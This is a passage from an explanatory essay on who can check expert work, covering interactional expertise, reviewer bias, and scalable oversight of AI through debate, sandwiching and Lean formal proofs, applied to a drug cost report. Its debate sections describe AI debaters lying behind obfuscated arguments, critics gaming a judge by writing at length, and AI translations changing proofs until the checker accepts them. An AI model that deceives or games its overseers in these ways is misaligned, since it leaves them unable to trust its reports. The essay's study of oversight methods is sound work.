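| Collins | 25 | 18 | 27 | 20 |

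The markers' task was much like a reviewer's, so their marks are more useful here than Collins's own score. The specialists' marks for their colleagues and for astronomers in a neighbouring field differed by eight points. For the two physicists from other fields, the difference was only four points on average, and one of them gave nearly the same marks to everybody. The last pair of social scientists could not distinguish the groups at all. These numbers are only suggestive, since each column had just two or four markers, and nobody had planted errors for the markers to find. Still, the results fit the claim that a near-expert, meaning a reviewer from the same broad field, can miss much of what is obvious to a deep expert who has worked on the exact question.

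Collins also marked the answers himself, and one of his mistakes shows how interactional expertise decays. A question asked why engineers might build a future detector underground. He thought the physicists had got it wrong, because he remembered that the main reason was to escape small changes in gravity caused by moving air. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but the physicists had since concluded that ripples in the ground mattered more. In a real review, he would have raised a false alarm despite having once passed as a specialist.

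### Choosing reviewers for the drug report

An organization that needs a reviewer can rarely run an imitation game for every candidate. The 2007 book considers credentials, experience and track record as outward signs of expertise, and Collins and Evans rate credentials lowest. A rule based on credentials would have excluded the Cumbrian farmers, and it can't distinguish the gravitational-wave physicists from the astronomers who scored 19. Lekelia Jenkins's study of dolphin deaths in the US tuna fishery, which the Cardiff list also summarizes, found that formal credentials did not reliably show who had the necessary expertise.

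A track record is better evidence because it shows that someone has been right before. But people like the farmers may not have had a chance to build one that outsiders can see, and past success can mislead. Linus Pauling had won two Nobel Prizes when he argued that large doses of vitamin C could cure cancer, and very few specialists took that work seriously.

Of the three signs of expertise, Collins and Evans prefer experience, with some conditions. They point out that nobody becomes an expert by lying in bed for years, because there is no skill to learn. A practiced astrologer has a skill, but not one that bears on a scientific question. They based this ranking on argument and case studies, and did not measure which sign best predicts whether a reviewer finds errors.

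In the drug report, a reviewer who knows the primary source can confirm the main trial's figure for hospital admissions. To know whether lung researchers trust that trial, a reviewer needs to talk to them regularly. For the pooled estimate, the scheme favors a statistician who has combined trials of lung drugs over one who has worked only in an unrelated field, such as crop yields.

Patients are like the farmers when the claim is about what the breathlessness score means in daily life, because they have years of relevant experience but no certificate. That experience does not qualify them to judge whether the drug caused the improvement. Collins and Evans make this distinction in the controversy over the MMR vaccine, where some parents had watched their children develop symptoms of autism soon after vaccination, but this did not qualify them to judge whether the vaccine was the cause.

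The cost model needs review by a health economist who has built models of chronic lung disease. An economist who has modeled only cancer drugs would have referred expertise. They would know where cost models tend to go wrong, but might not notice an unrealistic assumption about how quickly lung function declines.

Specialists lose their special authority on the final claim, that the health service should fund the drug. Collins and Evans divide public decisions into a technical phase, in which expertise determines who may contribute, and a political phase, in which everyone affected has a right to be heard. How to spend public money is a political question, so a lung physician's view on it counts as one citizen's view among many.

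### Whether the reviewer must be a practitioner

Reviewers don't have to be practitioners. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) argue that reviewers often haven't done the kind of work they are judging, so journals could not referee papers and funders could not assess proposals unless reviewers had interactional expertise.

In an argument in 2000, Barry Barish, who directed the LIGO gravitational-wave project, told Collins that a 40-meter prototype had already brought noise down to the required level, so the four-kilometer detectors would reach their target through their extra length. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique the full detectors would need to increase the light inside them. It had not. Barish accepted that the change could introduce new noise, although he expected this to be a tedious engineering problem, not a fundamental one.

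A good reviewer asks this kind of question because it identifies a difference between the test conditions and the conditions the conclusion is about. Collins did not think the question entitled him to overrule Barish, who was responsible for the decision.

Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of the 2007 book, rejects the idea that a sociologist who has learned what the specialists consider important could referee a technical paper. The reviewer would rather have a professional physicist from another field, who can handle mathematics, instruments and data. The reviewer also objects to the ban on mathematics in the imitation game, and quotes a gravitational-wave experimenter who said that mathematics was central to the work.

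Each side is probably right about different errors. Someone who can't do a calculation won't find a mistake in it, even with long experience in the field. The outside physicist could find the mistake but, judging by the marks in the 2015 test, might accept an answer that a specialist would recognize as weak. In the drug report, a programmer or an economist from another area could recompute the cost per QALY, while an official who has sat on lung-drug committees for ten years might be the one to notice that the comparison treatment is out of date.

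Replacing a practitioner with someone who has interactional expertise isn't easy, either. The philosophers Kathryn Plaisance and Eric Kennedy proposed a looser definition that would cover anyone able to "interact interestingly" with specialists, a phrase Collins and Evans had once used. Collins and Evans reject this definition because people who care strongly about a technical subject often believe they understand it when they don't. They would ask how long a person has spent among the specialists, and whether that person can tell, without an explanation, which publications the specialists find credible. An organization could test the second when hiring by giving candidates a list of real papers that includes a few discredited ones.

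### Better informed and more biased

People who know a subject well usually have opinions about it and friends who work in it. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) studied the panels that assess grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found that evaluators were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. According to an earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), the bias favored those projects.

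A panel that gives high scores to work close to its members' own may be favoring it or recognizing its quality, and the two effects are hard to separate. Li treated an applicant as close to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. NIH panels have both permanent and temporary members, and the permanent members have more influence. Among applicants cited by the same number of reviewers, quality was similar whether those reviewers were permanent or temporary, so it could not explain why applicants cited by permanent members did better. Li took that difference as evidence of bias. Panels were also better at distinguishing strong applications from weak ones when influential members worked in the same area, which was the evidence of expertise.

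Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias, so excluding everyone with an interest in the area could lead to worse funding decisions. However, the margin is small, and Li's evaluators were predicting the value of future research, not finding errors in a finished report. A lung specialist who wants more treatments for patients might well overlook an optimistic assumption about a drug but question a pessimistic one closely. That reviewer would then catch errors that count against the drug more often than errors that favor it, and a single average detection rate would not show the difference.

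Specialists can also all be wrong together. Gravitational-wave physicists ignored Weber's 1996 paper without reading it, which saved them time and was, as far as anyone knows, the right decision. But a field that dismissed a correct result would behave the same way. Adding a second reviewer from the same specialty does little to catch an error the whole specialty shares. An AI system that learned the subject from the specialty's publications may make the same error, and neither reviewer would notice it in the report.

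### Who decides which specialty is relevant

The scheme requires an organization to find someone from the right specialty, which assumes that it knows which one is right. Several sociologists raised this problem soon after the 2002 paper appeared. Rip (2003), in *Constructing Expertise*, criticized the choice of core-sets as a starting point. Wynne, whose study of the farmers supplied the main example, objected that Collins and Evans took the question for granted and so left out the dispute over who gets to define it.

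A review of the book in American Scientist (2008) gives an example from American courts. Thousands of families sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, claiming it had caused birth defects. Judges had to decide which kinds of evidence to admit from epidemiology, animal experiments, structural chemistry and the statistical pooling of earlier studies. Each kind had its own experts, and a chemist's skill did not settle whether chemistry could answer the question. The review concludes that the scheme works when one specialty is clearly relevant and much less well when several compete.

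Collins and Evans had already conceded much of this in their 2002 paper. They separate choosing the relevant fields from choosing experts within a field, put the choice of fields first, and admit that they have "almost nothing to say" about it. They suggest only that a field is relevant if its knowledge is continuous with that of the core-set, as sheep farming was with the study of radiation in the environment and astrology was not. They also defend working with imperfect categories, arguing that although most boundaries are blurred, the difference between someone who knows a subject and someone who doesn't is real, and public decisions can't wait for sociologists to agree where the line falls.

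That is a fair defense of having categories, but it doesn't help a judge choose between an epidemiologist and a chemist when both their fields meet the continuity test. Asking about one claim at a time makes the choice easier, since few people would ask a programmer to review a questionnaire score. The choice is still difficult for claims like the pooled estimate in the drug report, where a statistician may accept the calculation while a lung physician insists that the six trials enrolled patients with different diseases. Whoever decides between them will usually lack the full expertise of either, which raises the philosopher Alvin Goldman's question of how a novice can know which expert to trust.

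## The case for non-experts with structured help

Goldman's question gets harder if the expert is an AI system that knows more than any human specialist. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that powerful AI systems already match and sometimes surpass human experts on a range of demanding tasks. If AI surpassed human experts in health economics, the health service could still ask the country's best health economist to check a cost model, but the economist would be like an amateur reviewing a professional's work.

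Scalable oversight researchers study how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check. They conclude that protection in these cases would have to come from the procedure, and they look for rules that lead a judge (their word for the reviewer) to the right verdict even though the AI knows far more. Courts do something similar when jurors with no medical training decide a malpractice case after hearing experts for both sides.

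### One claim under three procedures

Suppose the drug report's cost model assumes that the drug keeps cutting hospital admissions by 18 percent for the rest of each patient's life. The main trial lasted only two years, and the reduction fell from 26 percent in the first year to 10 percent in the second, for an average of 18 percent. If the benefit keeps fading, the drug costs well over £35,000 per QALY, above NICE's new range. The judge is a hospital manager who can read a table but has never seen a cost model.

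The simplest help is a critique, in which a second AI system reads the report and writes down what seems wrong with it, for instance that the model extends a two-year average over a lifetime although the yearly figures fall. The manager opens the trial paper, finds the two figures and flags the claim. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to write critiques of summaries, which helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Their measurements also suggested that models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into a critique, so a critique that finds nothing wrong is weak evidence that the report is sound. Because nobody answers the critic, the manager also has to recognize false objections without help.

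In consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a baseline for debate. The experimenters assign the AI an answer to defend, which may be wrong. In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it believes. When the manager asks how long the benefit lasts, the consultant can reply that the model uses the trial's own figure of 18 percent, which is true but doesn't answer the question. Only a question about the separate years would expose the problem, and someone who thinks to ask it probably already knows that drug effects can fade. Collins could ask Barish such a question about power recycling only after spending years among physicists.

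Debate adds an opponent with a reason to raise the point. Two AI systems, here a defender and a challenger, argue for opposing answers, and only one can win:

1. The defender answers that the drug costs £32,000 per QALY, and the challenger answers that it costs more than £35,000.
2. The challenger leaves the rest of the report alone and attacks the assumption of a constant 18 percent.
3. The defender replies that 18 percent is what the trial found.
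4. The challenger points to the table in the trial paper that gives 26 percent for the first year and 10 percent for the second.
5. The defender offers an explanation, such as a reason why the second year was unusual, or has none. The manager looks at the table and picks the winner.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that, in earlier experiments, judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

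### Why a lie should be hard to defend

The proposal in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) rests on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A conclusion depends on supporting claims, which depend on further claims. If the conclusion is false, either a supporting claim or the step from those claims to the conclusion must be faulty. The challenger picks out the faulty part, and the defender has to justify it with smaller claims, at least one of which must again be faulty. Eventually the dispute reaches a claim small enough for the judge to check. The judge sees only one chain of claims, but it is informative because the challenger, who wants to win, chose it.

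Their clearest example is counting prime numbers. Suppose the defender says there are 80,000 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. The defender must then say how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. At least one of the two counts must be wrong, and the challenger picks out a wrong one. The defender splits that half in two, and the process repeats. After about 20 rounds, one number is left, and the defender's claim about whether it is prime is wrong. The judge only has to do some addition and test that one number.

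In the idealized theory, the judge is a program that can do only a modest amount of computing. When one AI system submits an answer, such a judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. Irving and colleagues prove that perfectly played debate extends this to PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a much larger class. PSPACE includes finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A novice can't tell whether a professional's move was good, but can count the score after two professionals have played the game out.

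The judge also needs to read very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a circuit with *s* elementary operations can answer a question, the judge needs to inspect at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits of the debate about it. For a million operations, that is at most 23 bits.

These results hold for ideal debaters and a judge who never gets the last step wrong. Irving and colleagues also intended debate as a way to train AI systems. If lies keep losing, the AI should learn to answer honestly, and after training it can answer without any debate. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) separates this goal from catching a false output when it appears. A health service that stages a debate over one report is trying to catch any error in that report, so it depends on the challenger in that debate finding it.

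### What the argument assumes

The judge must be able to check the decisive step. The dispute about the fading benefit depends on two numbers in a table, but a dispute about whether six trials are similar enough to pool may depend on many differences taken together. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that a debate follows one line of evidence, while many judgments require several. They suggest that one debater could summarize all the evidence and state a level of confidence in each point, so the opponent can attack any that are overconfident, but they warn that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

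The challenger has to be able to find the faulty step. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Irving explains that the debaters need similar knowledge and ability, because a stronger system could make arguments that its opponent can't answer. Two copies of the same model meet this condition, but they probably miss the same problems, as two reviewers from the same specialty would, and both might leave out the second-year figure as unimportant.

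Even a correct objection doesn't help a judge who believes or disbelieves it according to who made it. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the aim as a human who fully understands why the answer is correct and defers very little to the model. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker AI models judge stronger models' work on programming and logic puzzles. Adding a critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said.

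*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes one case in which a critic helped the judge and one in which it did not. In the first, a program had to build a tree of *n* nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a requested total. The critic pointed out that the total can never be below 2*n* − 1, so a tree with three nodes cannot have a total of 3, yet the program treated that request as possible. The judge derived the limit independently, traced the example and rejected the program, which it had accepted when there was no critic. In the second, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong result when *n* was 0. The judge drew up a table of checks that wrongly listed this case as handled separately in the code, and dismissed the objection.

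Debaters can also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. In preliminary experiments for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic with no limits on its output soon dominated by writing at length, because the judge favored long answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a stricter rule, under which the judge ignores persuasion and accepts a claim only if it passes a set of checks, each with a known maximum rate of passing false claims.

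### Sandwiching

Whether a hospital manager would judge such debates well is a question for experiments, but scoring the manager's verdicts requires somebody who knows the right answers. Nobody will know them for an AI system that has surpassed every expert. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, gets around this with a design called sandwiching, which uses tasks where one group of people knows less than the AI model and another knows more. The less knowledgeable group supervises the model, with whatever help the researchers want to test, and tries to reproduce the experts' judgments, which serve as the answer key.

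Cotra suggests, for example, that with structured help, people who can't program could supervise a model that writes code, and people who speak only English could supervise one that translates into French. The help might be a debate, a model that explains technical terms, or a way of dividing the problem among many people.

For the drug report, the managers would judge claims without seeing the health economists' answers. Suppose the managers catch 30 percent of the errors working alone and 60 percent when they judge a debate, while the economists catch 90 percent, all at the same false-alarm rate. The debate has then closed half the gap between the two groups, and researchers can score critique and consultancy on the same scale.

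The experts' answer key may contain mistakes, especially on claims that require judgment. More fundamentally, sandwiching works only while some people still know more than the model. A procedure that passes the test might fail with a later model that can mislead the experts too.

### A flaw that nobody can find

The main theoretical objection came from Barnes and Christiano (2020), who were trying to make debate work. They organized debates between people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. *Debate update* calls this the obfuscated argument problem.

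They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest challenger can't tell which without finding a factor, and that takes an impractical amount of computing. If the challenger guesses, the debater splits the chosen range in two and the same problem returns. In the prime-counting example, the challenger could always identify the false half because the theory assumed both debaters had unlimited computing power.

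Spot checks don't solve this. If one step in 1,000 is wrong and the judge checks 20 at random, the judge has a 2 percent chance of finding it. The other 98 percent of the time, the judge sees 20 sound steps, as in an honest argument. A cost model with hundreds of inputs could put the manager in this position. Both debaters might be confident, based on hundreds of similar models, that £32,000 is too low for a drug like this, and still be unable to say which input is responsible.

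Barnes and Christiano think the difficulty comes from how experts know things. An expert can have good reason to be 90 percent sure of an answer but be unable to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check at every step. This is close to what Collins means by tacit knowledge. It is probably the most serious problem for the approach, because a judge who relies on explicit steps can't use such knowledge.

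### Estimating where the flaw might be

In an early reply, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) designed debates that an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computing. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

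*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a method that does not require the challenger to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, labels that probability too high or too low, and divides the subclaim further. In the last round, a person judges the small claim that remains. The prover gains points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and more points for larger errors.

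Suppose the prover divides a false claim into ten subclaims, only one of which is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator reports that exactly one is false and gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, for which the estimate is off by only ten percentage points, so the prover has little to gain. The estimator has rejected the overall claim without locating the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can limit the prover's gains in this way on average, using computation comparable to the prover's.

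The same tactic would also defeat a truthful prover whose argument needs every one of many steps to hold, because small doubts about the steps add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The truthful prover therefore needs a *stable* argument. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that these errors change the conclusion must satisfy

P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

where a small ρ means a robust argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of studies of a drug. Say that 40 of 60 studies find that it works, and the claim is that most do. At least 10 of the 40 would have to be wrong to overturn it, which gives ρ = 4. If only 31 studies were favorable, a single error would be enough, and ρ would be 31.

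Li and colleagues built a simpler debate on this idea. The challenger wins by showing that an argument is too sensitive to single errors, and otherwise picks a subclaim to examine. If the claim about the 40 favorable studies is false, at least 10 of them are wrong. A random pick then has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding one of these, and ten picks would all miss at most about 6 percent of the time. Their guarantee holds for each question, not just on average as the earlier one did. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better without assuming something about how people reach their answers.

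Barnes praised the mathematics of prover-estimator debate but said that it does not solve the original examples. Brown-Cohen and Irving agree that they have not settled whether most questions have stable arguments. Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models under these rules in *When Debate Fails*, and truthful play did not emerge. Their models had one billion parameters, however, so the result provides little evidence about the strongest models.

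The cost model is a hard case for both protocols. The figure of £32,000 is right only if the code, the prices, the health weights and the assumption about lasting benefit are all right, so the argument for it is unstable even when every part is correct. The protocols would then reject a true claim, which is safe but unhelpful. Independent evidence could make the argument more stable. If five teams built separate models and four arrived at about £32,000, a mistake by one team would no longer be enough to undermine the figure.

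### What the judge still has to know

Somebody has to decide whether the five models are independent. They aren't if every team took its assumption about lasting benefit from the same trial, and a person with no experience of cost models might not think to check this.

The judge also has to see whether the small claims, if true, would settle the large one. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify this. The hospital manager can confirm that the reduction in admissions fell from 26 to 10 percent, but judging whether the reduction will keep shrinking or level off takes a lung physician or a statistician who knows how such drugs behave. The debate still saves the physician a lot of time, because she has to answer one question about two figures instead of reviewing a forty-page report.

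Irving and colleagues hope that logic can sometimes replace knowledge of the subject. In an example from abstract algebra, both debaters agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. A judge who doesn't know these terms can still conclude that the free functor is unique. Irving and colleagues expect the example to make readers uneasy, and ask whether a debater could include, unnoticed, a statement that only appears logical.

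All these protocols rely on the person's answer to the last question. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already believes its conclusion. They suggest training judges, taking a majority vote of several, and giving more weight to those who judge well. But a majority vote can't supply experience none of the judges has, so a debate about the breathlessness score still needs patients among its judges.

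## The case for work that can be checked without a specialist

The fourth view is that people should, wherever they can, ask AI systems for work that a machine or a generalist can check, so that the reviewer needs less expertise, or expertise of a different kind. For example, a debate over where the factors of RSA-2048 lie may never reach a sound verdict, but if an AI system provides two factors, anyone can multiply them and compare the result with the original number. This check takes a moment and requires no knowledge of number theory, even if finding the factors took extraordinary skill.

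Mathematicians have gone furthest in making work checkable without a specialist, because a computer can check a whole proof written in a suitable language. Until recently, writing proofs this way took too much work for everyday use. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) notes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. This year Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines of formal proof for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own results.

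### What a proof checker does

A proof checker is a program that confirms that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. Lean, the one most mathematicians use, is also a programming language. A formal statement is a theorem written in such a language, and a formal proof is code that the checker tests against that statement.

In the programming language Lean, every statement is a type, meaning a category of data like "whole number" or "text", and a proof is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "*p* and *q*" is a pair containing a proof of *p* and a proof of *q*. To prove that "*p* and *q*" implies "*q* and *p*", a mathematician writes a function that swaps the two halves of the pair. Lean checks that the function returns the right type of object, much as other programming languages check that a function meant to return a number doesn't return text. A long proof combines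 a huge number of steps like this one.

The kernel makes the final check. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, put its size at about 8,000 lines of code and explain that it is the only component anyone has to trust. It doesn't matter how unreliably a language model searches for a proof, because the kernel checks only the finished proof.

Proof-checking kernels can have bugs. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) describes a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, that was accepted by both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independently written checker. Paulson knew of no case in which a separate checker had caught an error that the main one had missed. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that developers quickly fixed the bug, and that nanoda caught all the other mistakes that an AI search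 then found in the kernel.

Lean now comes with four additional kernels. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's creator says that one of them, con-leche, has a formal proof of consistency that assumes ordinary set theory is consistent. Another is a translation of con-leche into a different programming language, which guards against faults in the software that runs the original. A false proof would have to pass all of these kernels, so for an important theorem, an error in the kernel is now a much smaller worry than an error in the statement.

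### What a person still has to confirm

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, explains that Lean can check whether a statement has been proved, but not whether it is the statement the author intended. The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, which may exploit bugs or mislead the user, and recommends its strictest checks for both. After those checks, a person still has to confirm that the formal statement says what its author meant, that its definitions are the standard ones and that it contains no added assumptions.

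Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the Imperial College mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example of a wrong statement. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Someone might write it in Lean by letting *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* stand for any natural numbers and stating:

n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

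Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement should require *a*, *b* and *c* to be greater than zero.

Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would discover that mistake, because a false statement has no proof. A mistranslated statement that happens to be true is more dangerous because it can still be proved. In one case from the Zulip Chat Archive, which preserves discussions among Lean users, an AI coding assistant translated an inequality containing *n* to the power 3/2. Lean treated 3/2 as division of whole numbers, which drops the remainder and gives 1, so the formal version was about *n* itself. The reviewer approved the translation because it compiled and "looked" right. The project had a valid proof of the unintended inequality before another contributor noticed the problem.

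Reviewers need to check the definitions a theorem relies on, because a theorem about "primes" is worthless if an earlier line defines a prime as any odd number. They can skip most of this checking when the statement uses only terms from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, whose definitions experts have examined.

Lean can list every axiom that a proof depends on, so a reviewer can check for extra assumptions. Ordinary mathematics needs three axioms, including one that lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. Any other axiom on the list should make the reviewer suspicious.

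An assumption can also be part of the theorem. Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* describes how, in May 2026, the company Logical Intelligence formalized an AI-generated counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős. The company proved that the counterexample works *if* a certain deep theorem of number theory is true. That theorem takes more than 100 pages to prove, and the Lean code didn't prove it. A month later, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI guided ChatGPT to a version that assumed only the axioms. Both versions were correct, but a reader who overlooked the "if" in the May version would have thought it proved the counterexample unconditionally.

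### The mathematics of 2026

In the same post, Buzzard describes a very quick check. In July a colleague sent him a 12-page paper containing an OpenAI model's purported answer to a 60-year-old question from the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck. Buzzard replied that he didn't read informal AI-generated mathematics and asked for a Lean version, which another AI model produced within four hours. He scanned the 1,076-line file to make sure it contained no code that could damage his computer. He then needed less than five minutes to confirm that the statement used only Mathlib's concepts and meant that a counterexample exists, and that the proof compiled.

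Days earlier, Buzzard had read an AI-written exposition in the same area of algebra and missed a false claim, which an AI tool then found. So the Lean check was faster and more reliable than an expert's reading. A hospital manager could have compiled the file, but it took an expert to know whether the statement answered Grothendieck's question.

Formal proof was optional in OpenAI's October 6 release of 722 manuscripts, and about 45 percent came with Lean code. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers, all without Lean code, because of a sign error. But Xena found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't include a statement of the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, while its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. A reader who saw "includes Lean code" and checked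 no further would be falsely assured, as would a reader who trusted a cost model because a physician had signed it.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, had a much better check. Levent Alpöge released it on November 20. Alpöge had found it with Anthropic's Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct, on four grounds:

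1. The statement is Mathlib's own, which specialists in Lean and in number theory had vetted.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two separate tools had compared the theorem Alpöge proved with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
4. Several kernels had accepted the proof, working from an exported copy so that no malicious code in the original could interfere.

The formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis is one line long. It says that wherever the Riemann zeta function equals zero, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of its input is 1/2. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published this statement in a journal article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 16 months before anybody had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit one. Machines checked everything else. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann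 Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that con-leche checked the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer, and explains how others can repeat the check.

None of this required anyone to understand the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports a separate check that also found no errors. Rubinstein is using AI to help write a guide to the proof for human readers. The guide's November 22 draft had 265 pages and still relied on 13 intermediate claims that it did not prove.

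Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, object that a formal proof may not support the written proof it accompanies. When an AI translates an argument into Lean, it can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They say this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve.

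The written argument needs its own check if someone wants to learn from it or reuse it. But a reader who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the written argument and compare a single statement with its formal version. The general result does not rule out that comparison by a mathematician who knows the subject.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman makes a different objection. Friedman believes results that people have verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", since Friedman has not personally studied the proofs. The same is true of most readers, who rely on the people who wrote the kernels and reviewed Mathlib, but they don't have to rely on Claude.

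### Tests, rerunnable analyses and quoted sources

Few analyses consist of theorems, but weaker versions of the same idea apply to other kinds of work.

For code, the AI can supply tests that anyone can run. A health economist might list three for the drug report's cost model. If the drug has no effect, it should add no QALYs. If its price doubles, spending on the drug should double. And the number of patients across all the model's health states, including death, should always equal the number who started. A programmer who knows nothing about lungs can run these tests and read the results. Passing them shows that the code behaves correctly in the cases tried, but a model that wrongly assumes a lifelong benefit would also pass all three.

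A proof can cover cases that tests miss. Freer and Subramanian give the example of Cedar, Amazon's system for deciding who may access what. In a simplified version, a single "deny" in a list of rules must override every "allow". Testers can try a thousand lists, but a short Lean proof covers all possible lists. The developers still had to decide that "deny" should override "allow". Work on a Lean model of Cedar uncovered four bugs that testing had not found.

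The AI can provide the data and code behind a statistical result so that a reviewer can rerun the analysis. If the reviewer gets the same number, the AI did not invent it or copy it wrongly. But a rerun repeats any mistake in the code and does not test the choices behind the analysis, such as which trials to leave out.

For a factual claim, the AI can attach the exact passage from the source and its location. Software can then confirm that the passage exists, which would have exposed Deloitte's invented quotation from a court judgment before the government paid for it. If the passage is plainly worded, a generalist can also judge whether it supports the claim. As with the AZT papers, though, a matching quotation doesn't show whether specialists trust the source.

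Automated checks have an advantage over human reviewers, whose detection rate depends partly on whether they bother to look. Software can open all 141 references as easily as ten. But an AI system may produce work that passes the check without being right, such as code that handles only the cases in the tests. Keeping some tests hidden from the system reduces this risk.

### Converting the drug report

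The health service could ask for the drug report in a form that makes as much of it as possible checkable in these ways.

| Claim | What a machine or generalist could confirm | What would still need judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 18 percent fewer hospital admissions | The quoted figure is in the trial paper | Whether specialists trust the trial |
| Pooled reduction of 21 percent | Rerunning the code on the data from the six trials gives 21 percent | Whether the trials are similar enough to pool |
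| A four-point improvement that patients notice | The trial found four points, and a cited study puts the smallest noticeable change below that | Whether that study's patients resemble these |
| £32,000 per QALY | The code passes its tests and gives £32,000 from the listed inputs | Whether the inputs and assumptions are realistic |
| The service should fund the drug | £32,000 is below the adopted limit of £35,000 | Whether the limit is right |

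Only the figure for hospital admissions can be turned almost completely into work that a non-specialist can check. The cost estimate becomes a conditional claim, like Logical Intelligence's theorem. If the drug keeps cutting admissions by 18 percent for life, and the prices and health weights are as listed, it costs £32,000 per QALY. Mathematicians could later remove the condition from their theorem by proving the missing one, but nobody can prove how well a drug will work in twenty years, so a lung physician has to judge whether the lifelong benefit is plausible. The hospital manager can at least rerun the model with a fading benefit and see that the cost rises above £35,000 per QALY, which shows that this assumption is worth the physician's time.

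Making only part of an analysis checkable without a specialist can reassure people more than it should. Suppose that 20 percent of cost models are wrong, nine in ten of them because of a bad assumption and the rest because of a coding error. This is roughly the pattern in NICE's test of an AI-built model, where coding errors explained only a little of the gap. Out of 1,000 models, a perfect code check would reject the 20 with coding errors and pass 980, of which 180 would still be wrong. The share of wrong models would fall only from 20 to about 18 percent, even though every remaining model had passed all its tests.

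### Where the expert judgment goes

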